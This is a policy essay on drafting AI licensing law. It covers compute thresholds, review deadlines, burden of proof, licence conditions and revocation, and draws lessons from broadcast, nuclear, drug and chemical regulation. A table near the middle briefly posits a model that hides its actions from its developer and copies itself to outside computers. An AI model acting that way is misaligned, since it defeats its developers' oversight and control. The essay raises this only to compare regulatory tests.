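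The EU combines a compute threshold with designation. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", but under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below that figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the AI Act, include the model's size, test results and number of users. Under one criterion, a model is presumed to have a large reach once 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it, which a popular but harmless model could easily achieve. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer of a designated model must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

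The American scheme of June 2026 goes further by keeping the threshold secret. The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". They had until August 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator.

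McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* warns developers that the voluntary framework could become a standard of care, meaning the conduct that courts expect of a careful company. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered but cannot work out the answer itself. IAPS, an AI policy institute, notes that the order does not settle which factors count or how much of the process the public will see. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not use the order itself to challenge a determination.

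Officials have good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train models on them and attackers could learn from them. Those reasons apply much less to the score that triggers coverage, so an authority can publish that score and the kinds of task it tests, just as an examining board publishes a pass mark and a syllabus but not the next exam. If even the score would reveal too much, a few outside experts with security clearance could check that officials apply the same score to every company.

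### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Suppose a statute sets its line at 10^26, and a developer's largest model so far used a tenth of that. If the developer's training runs grow fivefold a year, then

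years until it crosses the line = log 10 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.43

which is about 17 months. At fourfold growth it would take 20 months, and at sixfold 15. A law written for a few leading companies could therefore reach the next group in less than two years.

Meanwhile, better methods reduce the compute that a given ability needs. Epoch AI researchers estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. At exactly threefold, an ability that first took 10^26 operations would take a tenth as many after

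log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

or about 25 months. This estimate is much less certain than the growth rate. The range for the halving time ran from 5 to 14 months, and at the slow end the same fall would take nearly four years. The researchers also measured how well models predict text, so the compute needed for a dangerous ability may fall faster or slower.

The table puts the two trends together for a law passed when the largest training run is exactly 10^26.

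| Years after the law | Largest training run | Compute needed to match the best model at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

After three years, the law covers models trained with less than a hundredth of the compute used at the frontier, but not an efficient new model that can do everything that worried the legislators. These are projections, and actual growth will be less steady. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's data is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, already five times the American threshold and fifty times the European one.

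Raising the compute threshold keeps the number of covered models manageable but leaves out more of the efficient ones. Erben and colleagues advise the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP and use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argue that the present threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators can examine only a limited number. One of their options would automatically set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Under that formula, a model at today's frontier would fall below the threshold in about 17 months. By then, on the same assumptions, a new model could match that model's capabilities with about a fifth of the compute.

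This would be fine if the law is meant to give officials an early look at coming capabilities. If it is meant to keep a particular capability under control, the threshold has to fall as methods improve, unless society has learned to defend itself by then. Erben and colleagues pose this choice without settling it. The legislature should choose between these purposes in the statute, because otherwise officials will do so whenever they move the threshold or leave it unchanged.

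A compute threshold that falls over time would soon cover universities and small companies, so it suits a registration duty, which places little burden on them. For licensing, the statute can use compute to decide who must test their models, and the test results to decide who must apply for a licence.

### Moving the line, and limiting the power to move it

The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. Either the European Parliament or the EU's member governments, acting in the Council, can block the change within three months, and can extend that period to six. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the figure "when necessary", but lets the Commission decide when that is.

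The Commission has been slow to use this power. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. By February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the threshold as a priority for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026. The Act did not require the Commission to explain why it had waited,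 though waiting may have been the right decision.

California's officials have less power. The state's technology department must review SB 53's definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. This protects developers from an unexpected extension of the law, though it could remain out of date until the legislature acts.

A US federal agency takes from several months to several years to make a rule, including time for public comments, and White House review by OIRA typically adds several months for an important rule. An agency can skip some steps for "good cause", and the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for its October 2023 rule on chip sales to China. Congress can also write a shorter procedure into the statute.

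Export controls on supercomputers could not be updated as fast as the technology changed. In the 1990s the government defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could do per second. Ordinary computers kept reaching the threshold, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. In 1997 Congress made the president wait 180 days after reporting each planned increase, and it later cut the wait to 60 days. Eventually the measure itself stopped working, a problem that an agency with the power to change only the threshold could not have fixed. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the controls as ineffective at best for several years.

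Congress also has to explicitly grant the agency the power to define terms. In 2010 the Energy Department decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued because they thought anything over 1 was too powerful to count as small. The department won because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Courts no longer do so after *Loper Bright*, so an AI agency that relied on an implied power to define "frontier model" would find its definition harder to defend in court.

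A clause that let an authority move the line within limits might read as follows:

1. The threshold exists to identify models that may exceed, in biological, chemical or hacking ability, every model the authority has already examined.
2. The authority may set the threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 operations. It may not replace compute with another measure.
3. Every six months it publishes how many models and developers the threshold covers, and decides with written reasons whether to change it. A decision to leave it alone also needs reasons.
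4. It takes public comments for 30 days on any change and decides within 90.
5. A lower threshold takes effect after six months and does not apply to a training run that has already started.
6. The threshold is the same for every developer. The authority may designate a single model below it only because of that model's results on published tests, and the designation ends after a year unless the authority proves its case again.

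The range in item 2 determines how soon the legislature must act again. Starting from 10^26, an authority that raised the threshold to keep pace with the frontier would reach the limit after about 17 months, and one that lowered it to keep covering a fixed level of ability would reach it after about 25. A hundredfold range in each direction would double both periods. Drafters should choose the range by how often they expect the legislature to return to the subject, and accept that a wide range gives officials considerable power over small developers. Keeping compute as the only measure also has a drawback, as the supercomputer controls showed, but a change of measure is rare and important enough to leave to the legislature.

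### "Public interest" in broadcasting

Congress adopted the best-known vague standard in American licensing because officials had too little discretion. The Radio Act of 1912 required the commerce secretary to license every qualified applicant, and in 1926 a court held that he also couldn't make stations keep to their assigned frequencies. Stations then changed frequency as they liked and drowned one another out. The Radio Act of 1927 created a commission that could grant a licence only if doing so served the "public interest, convenience or necessity". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over licensing in 1934, and Congress has never defined the phrase.

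The first commission soon began judging what stations broadcast, although the Act forbade censorship. In 1930 it refused to renew the licence of a Kansas station where John Brinkley, who promoted goat-gland operations, prescribed his own medicines to listeners he had never met. A year later it closed the station of Robert Shuler, a Los Angeles minister who attacked Catholics, Jews and city officials on the air. Courts upheld both decisions. The commission had used the same power to take Brinkley off the air, which many people would have welcomed, and to remove a critic of local politicians.

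In 1940 the Supreme Court called the standard a "supple instrument" for the expert agency's discretion. The FCC later used that discretion to reverse its own policies without any change in the statutory phrase. In 1941 it told stations not to broadcast editorials. In 1949 it encouraged editorials as long as stations also covered opposing views, and in 1987 it stopped enforcing that duty.

In 1996 Congress narrowed the test for renewing a broadcast licence. The FCC must now renew if a station has served the public interest, has committed no serious violations and shows no pattern of abuse in its other violations. It can no longer compare the station with a rival who wants the same frequency. Renewal became much safer, but "public interest" stayed in the test, so a threat to refuse renewal on that ground was still credible.

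Brendan Carr, who became chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in January 2025, quickly reopened complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC stations that his predecessor had dismissed. That September he objected to remarks by the ABC host Jimmy Kimmel after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, and said "We can do this the easy way or the hard way". Nexstar and Sinclair, which own many ABC affiliates, said they would drop Kimmel's programme, and ABC suspended it the same day, for less than a week. Nexstar, which was then seeking FCC approval to buy another station owner, Tegna, for $6.2 billion, denied that the FCC had influenced its decision. President Trump suggested the same week that networks hostile to him might lose their licences, and in November he called for ABC to lose its own after a reporter's questions annoyed him. The licences are held by individual stations,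 some of which the networks own. In January 2026 FCC staff warned talk shows not to assume that they were exempt from the rule on equal time for election candidates.

The FCC did not revoke any licence over Kimmel's remarks, and it did not have to defend its view of the public interest in court. Cato's commentators fear that AI companies could face the same kind of pressure.

The FCC had reason to use a broad standard because frequencies were scarce and it had to choose among applicants who could all run a station competently. An AI authority does not face this scarcity, because licensing one developer does not prevent it from licensing another. It has to decide only whether a model is too dangerous, not which company would serve the public best, so its grounds for refusal need not mention the public interest.

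### "Adequate protection" in nuclear licensing

Nuclear licensing is a closer model for AI because its standard concerns only safety and security. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the regulator must find that a plant will give "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define this phrase either. In 1968, a federal appeals court called the scheme "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it left to the agency.

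The regulator, since 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supplied most of the content through detailed technical rules. It normally presumes that a plant complying with these rules provides adequate protection. An applicant can therefore learn in advance much of what it must show, though it could learn very little from the statute alone.

In 1987 an appeals court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may when it requires more than that. To impose an improvement on an existing plant, the NRC generally has to show a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost. Officials can avoid that comparison by classing the improvement as necessary for adequate protection. They did so after the Fukushima accident of 2011, when they ordered American plants to prepare to cool their reactors through a long loss of power. The order was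 probably sensible, since the accident had shown that the danger was real, but it raised the level of protection that counted as adequate without any change in the Act.

An applicant for a nuclear licence must prove that the plant is safe, but not always before building it. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the regulator permit construction of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit while some safety questions were still open, because the company would need a separate operating licence later. Justice Douglas objected that once a company had spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. Separate licences for training and releasing an AI model would recreate the problem Douglas described, because by the second decision the developer would have spent a great deal on a model it could not yet sell.

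On May 23, 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and applications to keep existing reactors running within a year. In the order, he criticised the agency for guarding against remote risks with too little regard for the drawbacks. He also told it to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk, and to rewrite many of its rules. He could not change the statute's standard of "adequate protection", but he could press the NRC to interpret it differently. Faster reviews may reduce waste, since some of the old delay had little to do with safety. They could also lead officials to find that a reactor meets the standard on less evidence, with no change in the statute's wording.

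### What an AI standard can refer to

Since 1986, the NRC's safety goal has been that a nuclear accident should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents. Engineers can estimate whether a plant meets this goal because they have years of data on how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable data on how often a new model will help someone cause a catastrophe, so if an AI statute set a numerical limit on that risk, estimates of whether a model met it would be invented.

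A statute can use less ambitious criteria that an authority can observe, such as whether people with no training complete a dangerous task more often with the model than with an internet search, or whether the model breaks into a practice network without help. It can also require a comparison with models already on sale, which gives officials a baseline even if they disagree about how dangerous any of the models are, and it can set security requirements.

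Each test also needs a rule for resolving disputed results. Suppose Alder's laboratory finds that Heron gives amateurs no useful help with a pathogen, but the authority's laboratory finds that it does. The results may differ because the laboratories chose different volunteers, used different harmless tasks in place of the real one, or put different amounts of effort into getting around Heron's safeguards. The statute could require the authority to publish its method before Alder applies, and to have a third laboratory repeat a disputed test. If the repeat test doesn't settle the dispute, the result will depend on who has the burden of proof.

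### Who has to prove what

American regulation of drugs and dietary supplements illustrates how much the burden of proof matters. A drug company must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. For a dietary supplement, a 1994 law makes the Food and Drug Administration prove that the product is dangerous. The agency proposed limits on ephedra, a stimulant in weight-loss pills, in 1997, but did not ban such products until 2004, after reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths.

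Suppose that after all the tests, an official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Heron gives real help with a biological weapon. Heron fails if Alder must show with 75 percent confidence that it does not give such help, but goes on sale if the authority must show with 75 percent confidence that it does. The burden of proof decides the outcome whenever the estimate is between 25 and 75 percent, and disputed tests will leave many models in that range.

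Requiring the authority to prove that a disaster is likely before it can refuse a license would be far too lenient, since even a small chance of disaster can justify refusal. But if the developer must prove that its model is safe in general, an official can refuse any model, because no set of tests can rule out every harm.

Splitting the burden of proof avoids both problems. The developer would have to prove that it ran the published tests properly and protected the model against theft. To refuse a licence, the authority would then have to prove that the model has an ability listed in the statute and gives materially more help than anything already on sale. It would not have to prove that somebody will misuse the model. If the authority proved its case, the developer could still get a licence by proving that its safeguards or a restricted release would keep that ability from people who might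 misuse it. The developer should have to prove this because it designed the safeguards and knows how they work.

The EU already shifts the burden of proof in a similar way when deciding which models are covered. If a model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the company must show that it "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk to avoid coverage. That is tolerable because coverage imposes a set of duties. If it meant a ban on release, a compute figure alone would be too weak a reason to put the whole burden on the developer.

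### A listed-harm test or a general safety test

A listed-harm test lets the authority refuse a model only for reasons in the statute, such as that the model gives real help with biological or chemical weapons or with attacks on power grids. A general safety test lets it refuse any model it does not consider reasonably safe. Three hypothetical models show where the two tests lead to different decisions.

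| Model | Listed-harm test | General safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Helps an amateur to grow a dangerous virus | Refuse | Refuse |
| Has no listed ability, but hides its actions from its developer and copies itself to outside computers | Must approve | Can refuse |
| Is no more dangerous than three rivals on sale, but writes satire that angers the government | Must approve | Can refuse |

The listed-harm test gets the second model wrong because its drafters did not think of that danger, or could not describe it well enough to include. Nuclear regulators had a similar problem. They designed their reviews around a set of accidents that a plant had to withstand, with much attention to a large pipe breaking. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a small valve stuck open, operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the reactor core melted.

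A general safety test lets an official wrongly refuse the third model. The official need not mention the satire, since they can always say that the safety evidence is incomplete. Judges may strike down or narrow the vaguest standards, but Alder would lose months of sales waiting for a ruling. An honest official could also refuse the model out of caution.

The listed-harm test is the better choice for a first AI statute, because people can see its mistakes and the legislature can add to the list. But waiting for the legislature is dangerous if the missing harm is irreversible. The statute could let the authority block a model for up to 90 days because of an unlisted danger that could kill many people or leave the model outside anyone's control. The authority would need evidence from test results or an incident. It would have to publish the ground, though not necessarily the dangerous details,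 and could not use the same ground again unless the legislature added it to the list. The authority could then block the second model while legislators decided what to do, but would have no basis for blocking the third.

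## Setting deadlines, defaults and conditions

Precise grounds for refusal do not restrain an official who makes no decision, so a licensing statute also needs a default rule for when the authority misses its deadline. Approval by default exposes the public to the risk that a dangerous model is released before the authority has finished reviewing the application, while further waiting harms the developer and the customers who would have used the model.

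The default also changes what a doubtful official has to do. Suppose an official has misgivings about Alder's model Heron but no firm evidence. If the default is approval, the official must object before the deadline and name a ground, but if the default is waiting, the official can leave the file alone. A default of refusal can be better for the developer than waiting, because it gives the developer something to appeal. In England, a builder whose local council has not decided an ordinary planning application within eight weeks can appeal as if the council had refused it.

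American law on drugs and on chemicals began with a default of approval, and Congress later reversed it in both fields.

### New drugs, 1938 and 1962

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and about 100 people died. No law had required the company to test it. The *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) required companies to file an application with evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Like the 20-day rule for securities, this was notification with a waiting period. The application took effect on the sixtieth day unless the government acted first. Officials could postpone that date to 180 days after filing, and could refuse the application after offering the company a hearing.

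The best-known review under this law was of thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The Merrell company applied to sell it in September 1960, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a doctor who had joined the agency a month earlier. Kelsey found the evidence insufficient, and before the sixty days ran out she told Merrell that its application was incomplete. When the company sent more material, a new sixty days began. She found the application incomplete several times, while Merrell complained to her superiors. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. Thalidomide harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States.

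Kelsey postponed the decision by declaring the file incomplete, a power that critics of permit systems distrust. She had no evidence of birth defects when she began, and worried mainly about other gaps in the file and later about nerve damage. Her case is probably the best argument for giving a reviewer some room to delay. It also shows the risk of approving by default, because the drug would have gone on sale if she had missed a single deadline. Even without approval, Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called research, which the 1938 Act hardly regulated. An AI developer could do much the same by giving a thousand business partners early access to a model while its application was pending.

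After thalidomide, Congress made companies prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and it changed the default so that a drug stays off the market if the government misses its deadline. Since 1962 the government has had 180 days from filing to approve a drug or offer the company a hearing, according to the text reprinted in *Statutory Context of the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act*. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review took 33 months in 1991, more than five times the statutory period. The new default contributed to the delay because nothing happened to the FDA when it was late, but companies also had to submit much more evidence and the agency was short of staff.

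### New chemicals, 1976 and 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before manufacturing a new chemical. The EPA could extend this period to 180 days. If the agency did not act in that time, the company could start production. Companies had to submit only the safety data they already had, so the EPA might have to find grounds for concern before the deadline without any test results.

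In 2016 Congress required the EPA to make an affirmative finding on a chemical's risk before anyone could manufacture it. When the agency is late, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for the finding. GAO found that from 2017 through 2022 the agency typically finished less than 10 percent of its reviews within 90 days.

| Law | Time limit | If the agency does nothing |
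|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 1938 | 60 days, or up to 180 | The company may sell |
| Drugs, 1962 | 180 days | The company waits |
| Chemicals, 1976 | 90 days, or up to 180 | The company may manufacture |
| Chemicals, 2016 | 90 days, or up to 180 | The company waits and gets its fee back |

The *New Chemicals Analysis* from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, lists 446 pending chemicals, 409 of which had been under review for more than 90 days. Some of those were within a lawful extension, and the association wants the EPA to look slow, but its count fits GAO's finding. In Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA's New Chemicals Review Process*, Bennett of PEER, a group that supports public employees, replies that the agency has only 36 scientists for this work and that companies sometimes send little more than a chemical's name and a summary of one study. The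 EPA receives about 500 notices and similar applications a year, or roughly 14 per scientist, and a single notice may need several specialists.

The change of default therefore shifted the burden of understaffing from the public to the manufacturers. This has some merit, because people exposed to an unexamined chemical rarely know about it, whereas a company with a product stuck in review knows what the delay costs and can press Congress for more reviewers. Drug companies did this in 1992, when they accepted a law that made them pay for their own reviews.

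### Evidence from drug review deadlines

Under the 1992 law, companies pay fees, and the FDA hires reviewers and commits to targets. By 2008 it aimed to decide 90 percent of applications within ten months, or six months for "priority" drugs, which promise a real advance in treatment. KFF Health News reports that the average review had fallen to 19 months by 2001, although no law compelled the agency to meet the targets. It is hard to separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the extra staff.

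The FDA's faster drug reviews may have been worse. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines. Drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs it approved at other times. The estimate was very imprecise because companies withdraw few drugs, and the true odds ratio could have been anywhere from slightly above one to more than twenty.

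Clark Nardinelli, an economist at the FDA, and two colleagues challenged the result the same year. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller et al., 2017), which Nardinelli and one of those colleagues co-wrote, used the agency's internal data on 219 drugs. It found no link between the timing of approval and later withdrawals or boxed warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label. But only 11 of the drugs were withdrawn, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. If half of all drugs were approved near a deadline and timing made no difference, at least eight of the 11 withdrawals would be among those drugs by chance about one time in nine.

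Schick and colleagues also found that priority drugs were about 3.5 times as likely to get a new boxed warning later. These drugs have the shortest deadline, but they also tend to treat serious illnesses in new ways, so the deadline may not be the cause.

Officials also rush when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia made nearly 19 percent of their approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia. None of these agencies had a quota to fill by those dates. Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reports of harm, even after the researchers adjusted for the disease and the size of the market. By their rough estimate, the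 rush causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They could not count the patients who gained by getting a drug sooner, so they leave open whether the rush does harm on balance.

Cohen and colleagues suspect that hurried officials lean toward approval because everyone can count approvals, while side effects may take years to appear. This may be compatible with the idea that fear of blame makes officials too cautious. The same official may ask for one more study when there is plenty of time, but approve the application when a deadline is near.

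The evidence supports setting a deadline for AI reviews, since reviews without one drag on, but also letting officials lawfully take longer over difficult cases. Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank", in which the agency re-examines some approvals from busy periods before they become final. An AI authority would have busy periods too, because a handful of AI developers often release models within weeks of each other.

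### Reviews of 30 and 60 days when a lead lasts seven weeks

Epoch AI measured how long each leading model stayed at the top of its capability index, which combines scores from more than 50 tests. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The next 17 models to lead, up to June 2026, did so for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch AI counted every change at the top, even when the scores were too close to tell which model was better, so a lead that customers would notice probably lasts somewhat longer.

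A bill now before Congress would limit reviews to 30 days, or 60 if extended, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Suppose Alder's model Heron is ready today and a rival will have a better one in 49 days. How much of its lead Alder loses depends on how long both its own review and the rival's take.

| Review of Heron | Review of the rival's model | Days that Heron leads |
|---|---|---|
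| None | None | 49 |
| 30 days | None | 19 |
| 60 days | None | 0 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 49 |
| 60 days | 60 days | 49 |
| 60 days | 30 days | 19 |

Reviews of equal length delay Heron's lead without shortening it, but reviews of different lengths move customers from one company to another. An official who spent 60 days reviewing Heron and 30 reviewing its rival would shorten Alder's lead by 30 days without refusing anything, and could give a plausible reason for the difference. The authority should therefore publish how long each review took.

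Some competitors would not wait at all. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Many of these open-weight models come from Chinese companies. If American developers waited 60 days and those companies did not, the gap customers see would shrink to about two months. Dean Ball wrote in June 2026 (quoted in Willison 2026) that developers recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competition cuts their margins.

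To compare the loss with the harm that a review might prevent, assume that leading the market earns Alder an extra $20 million a day. If the rival faces no review, a 30-day review costs Alder $600 million and a 60-day review costs it the whole lead, or $980 million. Assume also a 1 percent chance that Heron has a catastrophic ability that Alder's own tests missed. The authority has a 30 percent chance of finding it in 30 days, and a 40 percent chance in 60. The first 30 days are worth their cost if the harm, H, satisfies

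0.01 × 0.30 × H > $600 million

which means that H must exceed $200 billion. The second 30 days cost another $380 million and add only 10 percentage points to the chance of finding the fault, so they are worth it only if H exceeds $380 billion. All these figures are invented, but the pattern is probably real, since reviewers run the most informative tests first.

The calculation overstates the public's loss because some of the money that Alder loses goes to its rival, but it also leaves out the people who would have used Heron during those weeks. If the rival's model has the same dangerous ability and faces no review, the harm still arrives seven weeks later unless somebody uses the time to prepare. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes how Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software faults before the public could use the model, a chance that nobody gets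 when a review only keeps a model in a queue.

Delay is so expensive that developers would gain by paying for more reviewers. The money Alder loses in one day of delay would pay about 65 reviewers for a year at $300,000 each. As with drug review fees, the statute should set the fee and make it payable whatever the authority decides.

The default should depend on whether anyone can undo a mistaken release. If Heron runs only on Alder's computers and has shown none of the listed dangerous abilities in the published tests, it could go on sale when the deadline passes without a decision, because the authority can still have it withdrawn. If Alder wants to publish the model in full, or the tests suggest that it can help with a biological weapon, Alder should have to wait for a decision. It should then be able to ask a court to order the authority to decide, but not to order approval.

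### Conditions and what officials can get for them

Costly delays also give officials bargaining power. If an official can lawfully take another 30 days, and each day costs Alder $20 million, Alder will agree to almost anything that costs it less than $600 million. The official might want a discount for government users, a new data centre in a particular state, or a promise that Heron won't discuss some subject. The official can mention a concern, Alder can offer something, and the licence can arrive on time without anyone making a threat. In 2025 the US government obtained a 15 percent share of revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences.

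American courts have dealt with a similar problem in building permits. The Nollan family wanted to replace their beach house in California with a larger one. The state's coastal commission would allow it only if they let the public walk across their beach. The commission argued that the larger house would block the view of the sea from the road. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled for the family, because letting people already on the beach walk along it would not protect that view. The Court required the condition to serve the same purpose that would have justified refusing the permit. The ruling rests on the Constitution's protection of property, and courts might not apply it to an AI licence, so a drafter should put the principle in the statute.

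A closed list of licence conditions would help limit the authority's discretion. It might allow security measures, limits on who may use the model, monitoring for the listed dangers, and incident reports. For each condition it imposes, the authority would state in writing which ground for refusal the condition removes. A promise the authority obtained from the developer outside the licence would have no legal effect, and the authority could not later hold a breach of it against the developer.

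Limiting officials to a list of conditions would sometimes lead to a worse result. A model might be safe only with a precaution that the drafters did not think of, and an official bound by the list would have to refuse it. The statute could let the developer propose an extra condition, provided that the authority published it with the reason for accepting it. Officials could still hint at what they would like Alder to propose, but publication would at least let competitors and reporters question a condition unrelated to the risk, such as a discount for government users when the concern is biological weapons.

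### Renewal, modification and revocation

Each time a licence comes up for renewal, the developer has to bargain with the agency again. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company that applies in time to renew a licence for a continuing activity keeps the old licence until the agency decides. An AI statute should keep this default because it protects the company if the agency delays. The statute should also limit the renewal review to evidence that has emerged since the last decision. Otherwise an official could reopen a question that the developer has already answered, when thousands of businesses depend on the model.

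Requiring a review when a model changes could give officials more leverage than renewals do, because developers change their models so often. The bill that MeriTalk describes would require another review after "substantial modifications". If the law doesn't define "substantial", a careful developer will ask officials before every update, and officials can do it a favour by answering quickly. A better rule is to require a review when the model's scores on the published tests rise by a stated amount. The authority should compare the new version with the last one it examined, not the previous one. Otherwise Alder could make ten small updates, each below the limit, and end up with a very different model that nobody had reviewed.

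Another solution is to approve planned changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices. Since December 2022, a manufacturer has been able to include a plan for future changes in its application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Alder could describe the monthly updates it expects to make to Heron, the tests it will run on each, and the results that would make it stop. The plan would not cover abilities that Alder did not expect, and those are the cases where a new review is most useful.

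The history of drug approval also shows how revocation can apply a new standard to products already on the market. In 1962 Congress deemed the applications already in effect to be approved, but it also told the government to withdraw approval from drugs without good evidence that they worked. The FDA re-examined thousands of products over many years. One company, USV, had lawfully sold medicines containing a substance from citrus fruit for years, but submitted no adequate, well-controlled studies of them. The agency withdrew its approvals, and in 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected USV's claim that its products were exempt. That seems fair, because Congress had changed the standard openly and for everyone, which is quite different from an official tightening it for a single developer.

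An authority may get more from threatening to revoke a licence than from revoking it. If hospitals and banks run on Heron, switching it off would hurt them as well as Alder. Officials will therefore seldom do it, but Alder can't be sure that they won't. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to warn a company in writing and give it a chance to comply before revoking its licence. The agency can skip both steps if the violation was wilful, or if public health, the public interest or safety requires it. An AI authority could claim the safety exception in almost any case.

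Drug law has a tighter emergency power. Only the health secretary or acting secretary can suspend a drug's approval at once, and only after finding an "imminent hazard". The secretary must then promptly offer the company a hearing. In 1977 the secretary used this power against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. An AI statute could likewise name one senior official, require written evidence, and end the suspension after 14 days unless a hearing has begun. It could also let that official suspend one feature, such as Heron's ability to run programs by itself, and leave the rest in use.

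### Stopping the clock

A deadline means little if officials can decide when the time starts and stops. Since 2012, the FDA's ten-month target for most new kinds of drugs has run from the end of a 60-day check that the file is complete, so the review takes about a year from the day the company applies. In chemical reviews, the EPA's rules let the company suspend the review period. A company has a strong reason to do this if it hears a bad decision is coming, and the delay then looks voluntary.

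A statute could give the authority 60 days to decide on an application, with the first ten to list everything missing from the file in one letter. If it sent no letter, the file would count as complete. A letter would stop the clock until Alder replied. For example, if Alder filed on March 1, got the letter on March 11 and took 12 days to answer, the deadline would move from April 30 to May 12. Officials could ask more questions after that, but these would not stop the clock. If a test found evidence of a listed danger, the head of the authority could sign one 30-day extension, with reasons, which would move the deadline to June 11. Alder could also ask for more time, and the authority would publish the request and any contact with officials that came before it.

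Under these limits, Kelsey could not have delayed thalidomide for over a year. She would have had to refuse it formally, on the evidence she had in the winter of 1960. The 1938 Act allowed her to do that if the company had not supplied enough evidence of safety. A strict deadline is therefore safe only if the law also lets officials refuse an application for missing evidence. In an AI statute, officials would have this power because the developer would have to prove that it ran the published tests properly. If Alder's tests were too limited to rely on, the official could refuse Heron on that ground by the deadline, and Alder would know which tests to repeat.

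## Licensing chips and computing power

The United States already runs a large licensing system for AI, but it covers chip exports, not the training or release of models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which foreign companies may buy the most advanced chips. Few of the limits on grounds, deadlines and conditions described so far apply to BIS, so its record since January 2025 shows how officials use a broad licensing power over AI.

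### Why governments control chips

Advanced chips are easy to count, and officials can test a sample or stop a shipment before it leaves. Only a few factories make them, and a developer needs tens of thousands to train a large model.

The small number of suppliers also gives officials unusual power. Nvidia and AMD design most of these chips, so a decision about one product can change the whole market. In 2025, the government began requiring licences for two chips that the companies sold in China, which cost Nvidia about $5.5 billion and AMD $800 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China*. Losses of that size give companies a strong incentive to please the licensing office.

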